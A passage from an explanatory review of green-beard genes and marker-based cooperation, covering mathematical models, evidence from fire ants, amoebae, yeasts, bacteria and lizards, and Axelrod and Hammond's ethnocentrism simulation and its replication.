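This result depends on spatial structure. In *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, Traulsen and Nowak (2007) studied a similar model in which everyone mixes freely. They concluded that one would not expect Jansen and van Baalen's helpers to outnumber cheats in such a population.

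### How the number of markers matters

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, agents compare payoffs with randomly chosen others and tend to copy the marker and behaviour of those that do better. In one run with 50 agents and b twice c, red cheats replaced red helpers and stayed dominant for about 66 comparisons per agent. Blue helpers then displaced them, but blue cheats invaded about 30 comparisons later.

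Traulsen and Nowak calculated who is more common over many such cycles, assuming that mutations are so rare that each new type either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. When selection is weak and the population is large, helpers outnumber cheats on average if

b/c > 1 + 2u/v,

where u is the rate of mutations that change only an agent's behaviour and v is the rate of mutations that change its behaviour and marker together. The first kind can turn a red helper into a red cheat. The second can turn a red cheat into a blue helper, which the other red cheats can't exploit.

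If there are K markers and every combination of marker and behaviour is equally likely to arise, an agent has one way to change only its behaviour and K − 1 ways to change both. The condition then becomes b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1). The threshold is 3 with two markers, 2 with three, 1.5 with five and 1.2 with eleven, so most of the reduction comes from the first few markers.

Suppose again that b = 3 and c = 1. In an even mixture of red helpers and red cheats, the helpers average 0.5 and the cheats 1.5. In an even mixture of blue helpers and red cheats, the helpers average 1 and the cheats 0. With two markers, each helper is outscored by 1 by cheats that share its marker and outscores the other cheats by 1, so neither side has an advantage in the long run. With ten markers, each helper is still outscored by only one kind of cheat and outscores the other nine.

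Rarity protects a new group. A single blue helper among red cheats gets the same payoff as they do, because it has nobody to help and nobody helps it, so whether it leaves descendants is a matter of chance. Two blue helpers benefit from each other, while the red cheats still get nothing. The main danger is then a blue cheat. With two markers, a mutating red cheat can become one of three other types, so one mutation in three produces a blue cheat. With 100 markers, one in 199 does.

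Frequent mutation removes this protection by keeping a few cheats in every colour. In simulations with 100 agents, Traulsen and Nowak found that a higher mutation rate raised the b/c that helpers needed. Very large populations have a similar problem, because rare types take a long time to die out.

The condition is much harder to meet if separate genes control marker and behaviour. Suppose ten binary digits encode the marker, one encodes the behaviour, and each digit has a one in 1,000 chance of changing. For every 100 mutations that change only the behaviour, there is about one that changes both, so b would have to be about 200 times c. Changing the marker first and the behaviour later would not make the condition easier to meet. By the time of the second mutation, the new marker would have either died out or spread to everyone. If it had spread, a new helper would be surrounded by cheats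 with the same marker.

Traulsen and Nowak therefore argued that when separate genes control the two traits, markers also need spatial structure. This conclusion follows from their assumption that mutations are rare, but it isn't true in general.

### How often markers must change

Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation by phenotypic similarity*, also studied a population without spatial structure and let markers and behaviour mutate independently. They found that, in the best case, helpers are more common than cheats if b/c exceeds 1 + 2/√3, about 2.15.

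Each individual's marker is a whole number. A child has its parent's number or a number one higher or lower. Helpers help everyone with exactly their own number, and cheats help nobody. Over time the population forms a cluster that wanders along the number line.

The threshold follows from how much a matching number reveals about behaviour. Suppose that one child in the whole population receives a random new behaviour every 100 generations. According to Antal and colleagues' formulas, two agents with the same number then behave alike 99.5% of the time. If one of them is compared with a third agent chosen at random, the figure is 99.067%. The relatedness formula used earlier gives (0.995 − 0.99067)/(1 − 0.99067), or about 0.464. Hamilton's rule then requires b/c to be above 1/0.464, which is about 2.15. (The 99.067% isn't quite a population average, because it gives more weight to agents whose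 number is common.)

The figure of 2.15 depends on several assumptions:

- **Free mixing:** every agent interacts with every other, and a child doesn't have to settle near its parent. The result therefore needs no spatial structure.
- **A large population:** the calculation lets agents interact with themselves, which makes a noticeable difference only in small populations.
- **Weak selection:** payoffs have only a slight effect on the number of offspring. Antal and colleagues could therefore calculate who matches whom as if nobody were playing the game.
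- **One line of markers:** the numbers have no upper or lower limit, and each mutation moves a child by one step.
- **Rare changes in behaviour:** there is far less than one change per generation in the whole population. With one every two generations, the threshold rises to about 2.57. It grows without limit as changes become more frequent, because new cheats keep appearing among the helpers.
- **Frequent changes in markers:** there are many changes per generation in the whole population.

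The table shows how much the last assumption matters when changes in behaviour are very rare. The thresholds come from Antal and colleagues' formula. The middle column gives the approximate range of numbers that covers 95% of the population.

| Marker changes per generation, whole population | Range of markers in use | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 13 | 2.2 |
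| 100 | 40 | 2.16 |

When markers rarely change, helpers and cheats share the same marker for long periods, so a match is almost no evidence that the other agent will help. But markers don't have to change very fast. In a population of 10,000, going above ten changes per generation hardly lowers the threshold, and at that rate only one child in 1,000 has a different marker from its parent.

In both this model and Traulsen and Nowak's, passing the threshold means only that helpers make up more than half of the population on average. When selection is weak, their share may be only slightly above half.

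Helpers face the hardest case when agents match on only one trait. If agents have to match on several independent traits, such as an accent and a style of dress, a full match is better evidence that they have a recent common ancestor. Antal and colleagues showed that with infinitely many traits, helpers need only b > c. In *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition*, Kroumi (2026) proved that every additional trait lowers the threshold, and that the drop from one trait to two is especially large. Kroumi also let helpers sometimes help agents with slightly different markers. This always raised the threshold, so in this model it's best to help only exact matches.

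### Why markers can change too fast

If markers lie along an infinite line, faster marker mutation always makes cooperation easier. But most real markers have a limited number of forms. For such markers, Kroumi (2026), in *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces*, found that the threshold for cooperation grows without limit as marker mutation becomes very slow or very fast, so cooperation is easiest at a rate in between.

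The blue helper's descendants show why. Take two of them, each five generations removed from it, and suppose that a marker mutation picks a new marker at random from the whole set. If all the markers are equally common, the chances of a match are:

| Number of markers | Two strangers | Two descendants, 1% mutation | Two descendants, 50% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 91% | 10% |
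| 100 | 1% | 91% | 1% |

With two markers, a match is weak evidence of common ancestry because half of all strangers also match. With 100 markers, a match is strong evidence, but only if markers are inherited reliably. When half of all children get a random marker, relatives match hardly more often than strangers, however many markers there are.

Agents can do better by displaying only a few markers, even when many are available. In *Phenotype affinity mediated interactions can facilitate the evolution of cooperation* (Wu, Fu and Wang, 2018), agents could display up to 20 traits, and two agents were more likely to interact if they had more displayed traits in common. Each displayed trait lowered an agent's payoff. When it did so only very slightly, cheats that displayed nearly every trait could exploit almost anyone, and they outnumbered helpers. When the reduction was larger, helpers that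 displayed very few traits did best. These helpers seldom interacted with each other, but cheats had difficulty finding the right traits to copy, and displaying more traits lowered the cheats' payoff. Agents in this model mixed freely, so the result doesn't depend on spatial structure.

### When some helpers give less than others

In all of these models, an agent either helps or doesn't, but a marker might also attract agents that give only as much as they must. Clune, Goldsby and colleagues tested this in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (2010), using 3,600 self-copying computer programs that evolved by mutation and recombination. Each program could donate up to 100 times. A donation used five units of the resource the donor needed to run and gave the recipient 50.

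In one version, a program had a green beard if it had made at least one donation to others with green beards. Programs evolved to give little more than this minimum, because a program that gave once among programs that gave twice would receive more than it gave. When Clune and colleagues required 25, 50 or 100 donations for a beard, the programs gave only about that many. A single beard could therefore sustain only the amount of help needed to qualify for it.

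Clune and colleagues then let programs donate only to others that gave exactly as often as they themselves did, as if every level of giving had its own beard colour. The average number of donations rose to nearly 100 and stayed there for thousands of generations. This kind of giving also beat the alternatives when offspring were placed at random, so it did not depend on relatives living close together.

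Altruism was stable here even though colour and behaviour were perfectly coupled. The software checked how often each program gave, so no program could display a colour that misrepresented its behaviour. Jansen and van Baalen studied colours that cheats could also have, so their results need not conflict with this one. Clune and colleagues thought it unlikely that a single real gene could change its carrier's colour, level of giving and choice of recipients at once.

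Clune and colleagues also argued that Jansen and van Baalen's result was due to kin selection, in which new groups keep forming before cheats reach them, and that this could not work in a well-mixed population. They are probably right that kinship explains the result. But Antal and colleagues calculated that a marker can bring relatives together without spatial structure, provided markers change often enough and behaviour changes rarely.

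### What spatial structure adds

Cooperation can survive among neighbours without any markers, so spatial simulations need a one-marker version for comparison. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (McAvity, Bristow and colleagues, 2011) describes a simulation of 40,000 agents on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours. Each agent inherited a separate response to each marker, so it could refuse to help others that carried its own marker.

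When c was less than a quarter of b, about 90% of agents cooperated, whether there were one, two, four or eight markers. When c was between a quarter and a half of b, more markers kept cooperation higher. Above a half, cooperation disappeared except with eight markers, where it was high on average but varied greatly between runs. These runs had no mutation, so cheats could not reappear in an area once they had died out there.

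In *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations*, Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han (2025) also found that eight markers could increase cooperation, but they used an easier game, the snowdrift game, in which an agent whose partner refuses to help still does better by helping than by refusing. They left 30% of the grid permanently empty and varied how the gaps were arranged.

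With eight markers, a low cost of helping and scattered gaps in the grid, agents that helped everyone made up nearly 90% of the population. Agents that helped nobody took over when there were two markers, a high cost and tightly clustered gaps. Persistent cycles also appeared only with two markers. In the game without a grid, the number of markers did not affect how common unconditional helpers were when selection was weak and the population was large. The increase with eight markers therefore came from combining them with spatial structure.

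Movement could weaken these spatial effects by separating relatives. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which long-distance migration reduced the share of agents that helped only those with their own marker, although they usually remained the largest group.

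## Do the green-beard genes found in nature resist cheats?

The modeller decides how often cheats appear in a model, but in a living organism that depends on what the gene does and on what a mutant would lose by breaking it. Biologists have proposed green-beard genes in ants, amoebae, yeasts, bacteria and a lizard. They have made cheating mutants of several of these genes in the laboratory but have seldom found one in the wild.

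### Fire ants

Colonies of the red imported fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, have either one egg-laying queen or many. In colonies with many, every laying queen has one copy each of two versions, B and b, of a gene called Gp-9. Queens with two copies of b die young from internal causes. In *Selfish genes*, Keller and Ross (1998) investigated what happens to queens with two copies of B.

They took young queens out of their colonies and kept each for three days with workers but no other queen, which makes a young queen start to mature. They then put each queen back and recorded any attacks during the next five minutes. They tested the queens' genes only afterwards, so the genetic results could not influence the scoring.

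| Queen's genes | Attacked at 7–10 days old | Attacked at 11–14 days old |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 61% of 90 | 91% of 11 |
| Bb | 0% of 275 | 0% of 327 |
| bb | 0% of 5 | 0% of 11 |

In a separate test, Keller and Ross let the attacks continue, and all 50 queens died within 15 minutes. The killing helps b to spread because it removes rivals that lack b. It does the colony little harm, since the colony's output depends more on the number of workers than on the number of queens.

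The workers evidently recognize queens by smell. Keller and Ross rubbed ten workers against BB queens and returned them to the nest, where other workers killed four of them. They did the same with ten workers rubbed against Bb queens, and all ten survived.

If b is a green beard, the workers that kill queens should carry it too. Keller and Ross collected five workers from around each of 47 queens under attack and 47 that had not been attacked. Of the workers around attacked queens, 79% carried b, compared with 66% of those around the others. Carriers were no more common than expected among workers attacking ants of another species, so the difference wasn't simply due to carriers being more aggressive.

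The difference between 79% and 66% is hard to interpret because attackers pack so tightly around a queen that Keller and Ross couldn't separate them from bystanders. If only carriers attack, about four in ten workers around the attacked queens were attacking. If all those workers were attacking, workers without b joined in about half as readily as carriers.

Later descriptions leave room for the second possibility. *Has gene expression neofunctionalization in the fire ant antennae* (Dang, Cohanim and colleagues, 2019) states that workers with and without b both kill BB queens in many-queen colonies. A worker without b that does this kills a queen with its own version of the gene. It may be joining attacks that carriers start. *Supergene regulation of ant social organization* notes that a fire ant colony's organization seems to depend on the proportion of its workers that carry b. In either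 case b still benefits, but individuals that lack it do some of the harm.

Keller and Ross suspected that the cause might be a neighbour of Gp-9. Geneticists have since found that b marks a block of about 600 genes, a supergene called Sb. *Biased social chromosome transmission in males of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta* (Hettesheimer, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the supergene to three inversions, which are stretches of chromosome that have flipped. They stop Sb from exchanging genes with the ordinary version of the chromosome, so recombination can't easily separate the odour from the response to it. Two copies of Sb could still exchange genes with each other, but only in bb queens, which rarely live to reproduce. This is close to what Hamilton imagined in 1964, though Sb does more than he required. Madgwick and colleagues point out that it also causes colonies to accept more than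 one queen, so it directs help as well as harm.

Zeng, Millar and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization of Queen Supergene Pheromone in the Red Imported Fire Ant*, identified the odour as a blend of unsaturated hydrocarbons, waxy compounds that queens with Sb produce in quantity and other queens hardly produce at all. The researchers offered groups of about 5,000 workers two queen-sized pieces of paper. One carried an extract from newly fertile queens without Sb, and the other usually carried the same extract plus the chemicals under test. The blend affected the workers only when combined with other compounds that show a queen is fertile. This fits the finding that workers attack BB queens only as the queens mature.

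The odour alone is easy to fake. When Zeng and colleagues treated paper with the full extract from queens of many-queen colonies, workers carried the paper into the nest and typically kept it there for hours. The protection against false beards is therefore genetic, because a queen is very unlikely to inherit the odour without the rest of the supergene.

A mutation could still produce a false beard by switching off the aggression and leaving the odour. Madgwick and colleagues found little evidence of false beards for this gene or any other candidate. In fire ants, one reason may be that a false beard would gain little by not attacking. Workers are sterile, so a worker that attacks a queen doesn't risk any offspring of its own.

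The killing may also explain less of the supergene's success than it first seemed to. Female larvae with Sb are more likely to become queens rather than workers. Sb is also unusually common among fertile males, although their mothers have one copy of each version and should pass each to half their sons. After correcting for uneven sampling, Hettesheimer and colleagues found Sb in 78% of adult males and 69% of male pupae, so most of the imbalance arises before the pupal stage, through a mechanism they haven't yet identified.

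They also tested whether workers kill adult males that lack Sb. Workers killed more than half of the fertile males, with no clear preference between the 13 without Sb and the 15 with it, though a moderate preference could have been missed in a sample this small. The colonies also contained many sterile males with two sets of chromosomes. Workers killed 47% of those with two copies of Sb and 14% of those with one, so the supergene does not reliably protect males.

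Alpine silver ants have a separately evolved supergene that also favours many-queen colonies. Hettesheimer and colleagues note that eggs without the supergene fail to hatch in those colonies, so it can spread without any recognition between adults. However, *Supergene regulation of ant social organization* reports that young colonies whose workers carried the supergene were more likely to merge with other colonies that had it. If the workers recognize the supergene in each other, it could be a helping green beard.

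### Social amoebae

When *Dictyostelium* cells starve and build a fruiting body, about 20% of them die forming the stalk and the rest become spores. A cheat avoids becoming part of the stalk.

Queller and colleagues mixed normal cells with mutants that lacked the sticky protein csa produces. On agar the mutants cheated, because less sticky cells were more likely to end up among the spores. On soil, normal cells pulled each other into the fruiting body and tended to leave the mutants behind. The mutants had lost the marker and the helping behaviour together, as Haig's argument requires, but whether that loss benefited them depended on the surface. Since csa doesn't vary in the wild, it is unclear how often normal cells and such mutants compete there.

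Two neighbouring genes, tgrB1 and tgrC1, do vary in the wild and are among the most variable in the amoeba's genome. In the signal-and-receptor system mentioned earlier, tgrC1 produces the signal and tgrB1 the receptor. Cells with matching versions build a fruiting body together, while mismatched cells tend to separate. Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues (2017) found in *A polychromatic ‘greenbeard’ locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba* that natural differences in these genes predict which strains cooperate, because these differences change how strongly the proteins bind.

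This showed that the genes affect the choice of partner, but not that they cause altruism. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* (2024) describes a more direct test with two kinds of mutant. One had a receptor that was always active, even without the signal. The other lacked the receptor but still made the signal. The table compares how many spores each side produced in an equal mixture with how many it produced alone.

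| Mutant | Partner | Mutant's spores | Partner's spores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor always active | Normal cells | No clear change | Up 24% |
| Receptor missing | Normal cells | More than 7 times as many | Down 24% |
| Receptor missing | Receptor always active | More than 8 times as many | Down 37% |

Cells with the active receptor gathered in the regions that form the stalk, and their partners benefited. A second mutation that activated the receptor raised the partners' spore production by 33%. The mutants themselves did not produce measurably fewer spores in either case, so the experiment shows more clearly that they helped their partners than that they lost spores by doing so. The first test was repeated only four times, so a small loss would have been hard to detect.

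Cells without the receptor are the closest thing to a textbook false beard that anyone has made. They display the signal and gain from their partners, but largely stay out of the stalk. When experimenters tested two versions of the signal in all four combinations, these mutants gained only from partners with the matching version. Mutants that lacked both the signal and receptor genes did not cheat.

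Even so, this false beard would not take over. It made up half of the starting mixture and produced no more than half of the spores. Against partners with the active receptor, it produced 1.4 million spores to their 3.1 million, or 31% of the total. If the same ratio held in the next generation, its share would fall to 17%. The mutants produce more spores when mixed with partners than they do alone, but still fewer than their partners.

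The reason seems to be that a cell also needs the receptor for its own development. Removing the receptor keeps the cell out of the stalk but leaves it poor at making spores. A mutation that removed only the altruism might produce a more dangerous cheat. Researchers have not found either laboratory mutation in the wild strains they have sequenced.

Whether tgrB1 and tgrC1 are a green beard or a means of kin recognition is harder to settle. Madgwick and colleagues report that strains separate according to their similarity at these two genes, not across the genome. Laboratory strains that differ only at these genes also sort themselves into groups. But animals that recognize kin by a shared scent would also sort themselves this way if an experimenter changed only their scent. The two genes have so many versions in the wild that two matching cells probably belong to the same clone and share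 nearly all their other genes, which would then gain just as much from the cooperation.

Kin recognition would also make the system useful even if tgrB1 does not cause altruism. Earlier experiments showed that kin recognition protects cooperators from cheats whose mutations lie elsewhere in the genome. A cheat that arises in one clone can still exploit that clone, but it can't easily exploit others because its signal doesn't match theirs.

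### Yeasts

Brewer's yeast cells that produce the surface protein Flo1 stick together in clumps several millimetres across. The clump protects the cells inside it from alcohol and other stresses, but cells at the edge are more exposed, and those inside get less food and oxygen. In 2008, Smukalla and colleagues proposed the FLO1 gene as a green beard. They found that producers stick mainly to each other, even if they are unrelated elsewhere in the genome.

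Flo1 producers do not fully exclude non-producers. *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* explains that Flo1 binds to mannose, a sugar on the surface of every yeast cell, so a cell that makes no Flo1 can still get into the clump. Producers probably end up together more often because two producers can grip each other, whereas only the producer can grip when it meets a non-producer.

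The same review cites evidence that mutants with a broken copy of a related gene, FLO5, have spread in natural yeast populations. They may be cheats that live off the clumps of others, but the gene could also have decayed where clumping gave no benefit. Another yeast protein, Flo11, is harder to exploit because it binds only to cells that also make it. Daughter cells that make it also stay attached to their mothers, so these groups consist of relatives in any case.

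Wu and Han measured how well fission yeast excludes non-producers. They engineered a strain to make the clumping protein, Gsf2, whenever they withheld the vitamin thiamine. In normal conditions this strain grew more slowly than one without the gene. In acid, where clumping gives protection, it grew faster and reached a higher density.

Wu and Han then mixed the two strains equally. After 36 hours, producers made up more than 80% of the cells in the clumps and less than 20% of the free-floating cells. In another test, non-producers started at about 1% of the population, like a cheat that has just appeared. Their share fell in acid and stayed at about 1% without it. It is a little surprising that their share did not rise without acid, since non-producers grew faster when each strain was grown alone.

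Ordinary yeast may be worse at keeping cheats out than the engineered strain that produced the clear separation. When Wu and Han let unmodified cells switch on the gene naturally in response to acid, many non-producers ended up mixed in with the producers inside the clumps.

A yeast might also cheat by making a less effective version of the protein. Wu and Han compared two strains whose proteins contained 16 and 34 copies of a repeated segment. The strain with 34 copies survived acid less well, and when they mixed the two strains, it became less common inside the clumps. In this case at least, the weaker cooperator also got less protection.

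Wu and Han examined 36 wild strains and found broken copies of the gene in eight. They suggest that the gene decays where there is no acid stress, because losing it does no harm there. If so, these eight strains aren't cheats. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the strains live alongside producers and benefit from the producers' clumps.

### Bacterial toxins

Bacteriocins are toxins that bacteria use to kill other bacteria. Gardner includes them among the real examples of green beards, with immunity to the toxin as the marker.

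The rock-paper-scissors contest described earlier begins when a cheat stops making the toxin but keeps the immunity. Suppose again that making the toxin lowers a cell's payoff by 1 and that encounters with poisoners lower a sensitive cell's payoff by 4. Suppose also that immunity lowers a cell's payoff by 0.5.

| Share of poisoners | Poisoner | Immune cheat | Sensitive cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.4 |
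| 25% | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 5% | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

While poisoners are common, sensitive cells do worst and immune cheats do best, so the cheats replace the poisoners. Once poisoners make up less than 12.5% of the population, immunity is no longer worth having, and sensitive cells begin to replace the cheats. When sensitive cells are in the majority, poisoners can spread again.

In a well-mixed population, however, the cycle would stop there. A lone poisoner among sensitive cells gets −1.5, while the sensitive cells lose almost nothing. Poisoners can return only where they make up more than 37.5% of the cells that meet. On a surface, a poisoner's descendants settle around it, so a small patch can pass this threshold and start to grow. Different patches can then be at different stages of the cycle.

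A mutant can also restart the conflict by making a different toxin along with immunity to it, which in effect changes the marker. The mutant can kill cells that are immune only to the old toxin, so the old cheats have no protection until some of their descendants acquire the new immunity.

Some bacteria in nature are immune but make no toxin, like the *Streptomyces* strains described earlier. They did not necessarily originate as false beards. Some may descend from poisoners that lost the toxin, but others may have acquired immunity purely as a defence against their neighbours.

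### Membrane exchange in *Myxococcus*

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* has a surface protein, TraA, which binds to matching TraA on another cell. The two cells then fuse their outer membranes and exchange proteins and fats. *Molecular Recognition by a Polymorphic Cell Surface Receptor Governs Cooperative Behaviors* argues that the traA gene fits Haig's description, because a single protein is the marker, recognizes that marker on other cells and causes the exchange.

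Healthy cells can help damaged ones in this way. According to *The Limits of Our Explanation*, the exchange spreads damage from a few cells across the population and helps restore movement and spore formation. Material passes in both directions, so a cell that displays the marker can't receive membrane without giving some back. It can still give worse material than it receives, as any damaged cell does.

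Starvation creates a bigger opportunity for cheats. About six in ten cells die and feed the others, and only about one in ten becomes a spore. A mutant could have a matching TraA protein and still avoid dying, just as an amoeba could stick to its neighbours and stay out of the stalk.

The marker is also easy to copy. Madgwick and colleagues report that changing a single amino acid in TraA can move a strain into a different recognition group. But matching TraA is not enough for a safe exchange. *Infectious polymorphic toxins delivered by outer membrane exchange discriminate kin in myxobacteria* describes toxins that pass between cells along with the membrane and kill partners that lack the right immunity. Like the penalties for faking described earlier, these toxins harm only outsiders.

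This second check makes traA look more like part of a kin-recognition system. *Milestones in the development of Myxococcus xanthus as a model multicellular bacterium* estimates that there are well over a hundred TraA groups in nature, so two cells that match at TraA and are also immune to each other's toxins are probably close relatives. *Milestones* therefore describes the exchange as kin recognition, whereas *Molecular Recognition* stresses that TraA works regardless of relatedness. Both can be right, because *Milestones* is describing which cells meet in nature and *Molecular Recognition* is describing how the protein works.

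### Many markers, few known cheats

Genes that control fusion in a mould and at least two marine animals also have many versions. This variety is puzzling because individuals with the most common marker find a match most often and so receive the most cooperation, which should drive rare markers out. Biologists call this puzzle Crozier's paradox.

Cheats could resolve it if they became concentrated among carriers of common markers, as in the simulations by Jansen and van Baalen. But each marker should then have its own false beards, and Madgwick and colleagues found little sign of them. False beards may die out too quickly for anyone to notice.

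Madgwick's thesis explains how markers could be diverse without false beards. If cells contribute more to a group when their own type makes up more of it, a rare type contributes less and benefits from what the others provide. This would favour rare markers even if every individual followed the same rule. Diversity among markers is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

### Side-blotched lizards

The best-known candidate for a green-beard gene in a vertebrate comes from the side-blotched lizard of western North America. Barry Sinervo and colleagues reported in 2006 that blue-throated males settle next to other blue-throated males that are genetically similar but not close relatives. One male in such a pair may shield the other from aggressive orange-throated neighbours, to his own detriment.

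Genes in many parts of the genome seem to contribute to this recognition and cooperation. Recombination should therefore produce blue-throated males that accept protection without giving it, unless something else keeps the traits together. A preference for genetically similar males is also hard to distinguish from ordinary kin recognition, which can use the same cues.

### Which cases meet the definition?

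| Candidate | Marker | Help or harm | Cheats | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire ant supergene | Queen's odour | Workers kill queens without it | No false beard known | Workers without the supergene may also attack |
| csa, social amoeba | Sticky protein | Draws carriers into the fruiting body | Mutants without csa cheat on agar | No known variation in the wild |
| tgrB1/tgrC1, social amoeba | Signal protein | Carriers form the stalk for matching cells | False beard made in the laboratory, but not found in the wild | Matching cells may simply be relatives |
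| FLO1, brewer's yeast | Sticky protein | Protection in clumps | Non-producers can get in | The protein also binds to non-producers |
| gsf2, fission yeast | Sticky protein | Protection in clumps | Non-producers get in but did not spread | Wild strains with broken copies may or may not be cheats |
| traA, *Myxococcus* | Surface receptor | Exchange of membrane | No false beard known | Matching cells are probably relatives |
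| Bacteriocins | Immunity | Poison kills cells without it | Immune cells that make no toxin | Immunity may have evolved separately, as a defence |
| Side-blotched lizards | Throat colour | Defence against rivals | No false beard known | Many genes are involved |

The fire ant supergene is the strongest candidate for a full green beard in nature. It produces the odour, makes workers more likely to attack queens that lack it and gains from their deaths. The tgrB1/tgrC1 pair has all the required parts in the laboratory, but its history in the wild is in dispute. Bacteriocins qualify if the definition includes harm, though cheats seem to do better against them than in the other cases. Yeast's sticky proteins meet the definition only loosely, since they bind to cells that don't make them. The evidence is weakest for the lizards.

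The most useful experiment on fire ants would be to film workers in nests with different proportions of Sb carriers and test the genes of those that start attacks. If workers without Sb never start attacks, the supergene controls the behaviour of its own carriers, as a green beard should. If they attack as readily as carriers do in nests with many carriers, the behaviour depends more on the colony than on the worker's own genes.

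Biologists could collect fruiting bodies of the amoebae and *Myxococcus* from soil and compare the cells' genes. If the cells were alike at the recognition genes but no more alike than average elsewhere in the genome, that would suggest a green beard. If they were equally alike throughout the genome, kin recognition would be enough to explain the cooperation.

Neither experiment would measure resistance to cheats. An experiment that did could mix 1% of mutants lacking the tgrB1 receptor into normal amoebae and take the mixture through many rounds of feeding and starvation. The result should depend heavily on how many cells start each new group. If each group grows from a single cell, the mutants should disappear, because they make few spores alone. In large mixed groups they would last longer, and selection would have more time to favour a cheat that avoids the stalk and still makes spores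 normally.

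## Do shared markers produce help or hostility?

The fire ant supergene spreads by directing harm at queens that lack its odour, while the sticky proteins of amoebae and yeasts direct help to the cells that make them. Many groups fall between the two, with members who help one another and refuse to help outsiders but don't attack them. Axelrod and Hammond (2003), in *The Evolution of Ethnocentric Behavior*, treat favouritism and hostility as separate because the research they review found little correlation between them in people. Their simulation models favouritism, with ethnocentric agents that help only their own group and cannot harm anyone.

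### Favouritism on a grid

The simulation became well known through a later article by the same researchers, *The evolution of ethnocentrism*. It takes place on a grid of 50 by 50 sites, where each agent has up to four neighbours. An agent inherits one of four colours, a rule for treating neighbours of its own colour and a separate rule for treating all others. It can therefore be ethnocentric, help everyone, refuse everyone or help only other colours. The grid starts empty, and each period has four steps:

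1. A newcomer with random traits settles on a random empty site.
2. Every agent begins with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowers this by one percentage point, and receiving help raises it by three.
3. Agents get their chance to reproduce in random order. An offspring needs an empty site next to its parent, and each of its traits has a 0.5% chance of mutating.
4. Every agent has a 10% chance of dying.

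After 2,000 periods, 76% of agents were ethnocentric, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Although most agents helped only their own colour, one of four, agents helped in 74% of their encounters because 79% of encounters were between agents of the same colour.

When Axelrod and Hammond placed offspring on random sites, agents helped in 5% of encounters. When they kept offspring near their parents but chose partners at random, agents helped in 22%.

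In *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, Hammond and Axelrod (2006) also ran versions in which agents could not see colours and so had to help everyone or no one. The table shows how often agents helped.

| Version | Colours visible | No colours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (cost 1, benefit 3) | 74.2% | 75.3% |
| Double cost (cost 2, benefit 3) | 56.1% | 14.0% |
| Half of encounters with random partners | 57.5% | 44.4% |
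| No grid at all | 14.5% | 4.6% |

In the standard version, colours made agents choosier about whom they helped but did not increase the amount of help. Living near relatives was enough to sustain cooperation, so the headline figure of 74% is not evidence that markers produce it. The second row is better evidence. Without colours, at least half the population helped only if the cost was at most about 47% of the benefit. Colours raised that limit to 78%.

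### Colour as a sign of kinship

The four-scent simulation by Axelrod and colleagues, described earlier, was a variant of this one. After 2,000 generations, relatedness at the gene for helping one's own scent was about 0.33 between neighbours with the same scent, while relatedness at the gene for helping other scents was about −0.05 between neighbours with different scents. Helping gave the recipient three times what the helper lost, so Hamilton's rule favours it only when relatedness is above one third. Helping the same scent therefore roughly broke even, and helping a different one was a clear loss.

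Relatedness between same-scent neighbours had been much higher early on, at 0.63 after 25 generations. It fell because the clusters grew. In a large cluster, two neighbours with the same scent may have parents that lived some distance apart, so the scent is weaker evidence that they share a recent ancestor. This also explains why helping one's own kind never became universal.

Scents made a far bigger difference here than colours did in the standard version above, although the cost and benefit were the same. Agents helped in 91% of encounters when they could tell scents apart and in 16% when they could not. This is probably because an offspring whose parent had no empty site beside it could settle farther away, so neighbours were less reliably kin. As one would then expect, when Axelrod and colleagues halved the empty space, offspring settled farther from their parents and cooperation fell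 to 60%.

Cheats can exploit the marker in both simulations. As in Hales's tag groups, cheats ruin one group and another replaces it, but here the replacement happens at the borders between regions. Once refusers have taken over a blue region, nobody there receives help. Red ethnocentric agents next door still help each other, so they reproduce faster and fill the vacant sites along the border.

Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, argues that the model does little to explain ethnocentrism, because agents interact only with close neighbours, most of which are clones. The standard version supports this objection, since its agents cooperated just as much without colours. The double-cost version partly counts against it, because colours quadrupled the amount of help, though they still worked by identifying kin. Axelrod and Hammond suggest that people could pass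 on their group's marker and its rules of behaviour through culture instead of genes. The "clones" would then be people who had learned both from the same source, and the model would apply only to the extent that people do learn them together.

### Replicating the result

Uri Wilensky wrote a second version of the simulation while listening to Axelrod's talk about it. The results looked similar at first, but a closer comparison showed that Wilensky's version produced more cooperation and fewer ethnocentric agents than the original. Wilensky and Rand (2007) describe how they tracked down the causes in *Making Models Match*.

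A student had misread the new program's count of agents that helped everyone as a count of cooperative acts. Correcting this made the mismatch slightly worse, and Wilensky and Rand then found two real differences between the programs. Their program let agents reproduce before interacting, so newcomers could not benefit from help first, and the population was smaller. It also went through the agents in the same order every period, which gave some of them first choice of the empty sites throughout the run.

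| Measure | Original | Replication before these two changes | Final replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric agents | 76.3% | 67.8% | 74.7% |
| Encounters in which agents helped | 74.2% | 80.0% | 76.8% |

The remaining difference in cooperation was statistically significant, but Wilensky and Rand left it unexplained because the main claim was about ethnocentrism. That seems reasonable, since ethnocentric agents were a large majority in every version. The simulation by Riolo and colleagues was much more fragile, since some of its donation rates depended on an unpublished rule about ties. However, a replication that uses the same rules can't answer Jansson's objection to those rules.

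### How ethnocentric agents overtake those that help everyone

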